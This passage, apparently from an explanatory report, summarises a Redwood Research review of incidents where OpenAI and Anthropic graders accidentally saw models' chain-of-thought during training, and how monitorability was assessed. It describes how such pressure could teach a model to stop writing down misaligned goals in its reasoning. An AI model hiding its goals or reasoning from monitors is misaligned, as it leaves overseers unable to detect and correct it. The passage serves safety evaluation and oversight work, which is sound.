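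OpenAI mainly argued that access to the reasoning text had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer at Redwood Research writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small for the tests to detect. Graders that couldn't see the reasoning text might disagree about 3% of the time just because their instructions differed. If seeing the text changed 1% of the scores, the comparison could easily miss it.

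An effect that small could still matter over a long training run. The reviewer guesses that the run might have included ten trillion tokens. If the fault affected 1% of the scores in 1.5% of the attempts, it would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and learned to stop because the grader marked those attempts down, the average monitorability score would hardly change, even though the model had stopped writing the most important sentences. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed anything of this kind at perhaps 3%.

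OpenAI also trained models with deliberate pressure on the reasoning text, and nearly all of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the text sounds, didn't change substantially. This is fairly strong evidence that the accident didn't change those properties substantially either, but rare remarks about goals may respond to training at a different rate.

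Anthropic's similar mistake affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the same review. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't depend much on being able to monitor the chain of thought. The mistake would be more serious for a developer whose safety case does depend on it.

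OpenAI found the fault with a new system that automatically checks whether graders can see reasoning text. Developers who use drift alarms need a similar check for the alarms. At least one receiver test should stay out of the reward and out of any decision about which attempts to train on. This doesn't remove all the training pressure on the reasoning text, because training on final answers can also change its style. If a developer keeps restarting training until the alarm doesn't go off, the alarm is affecting which model gets kept, so the final checkpoint needs a test that wasn't used in those decisions.
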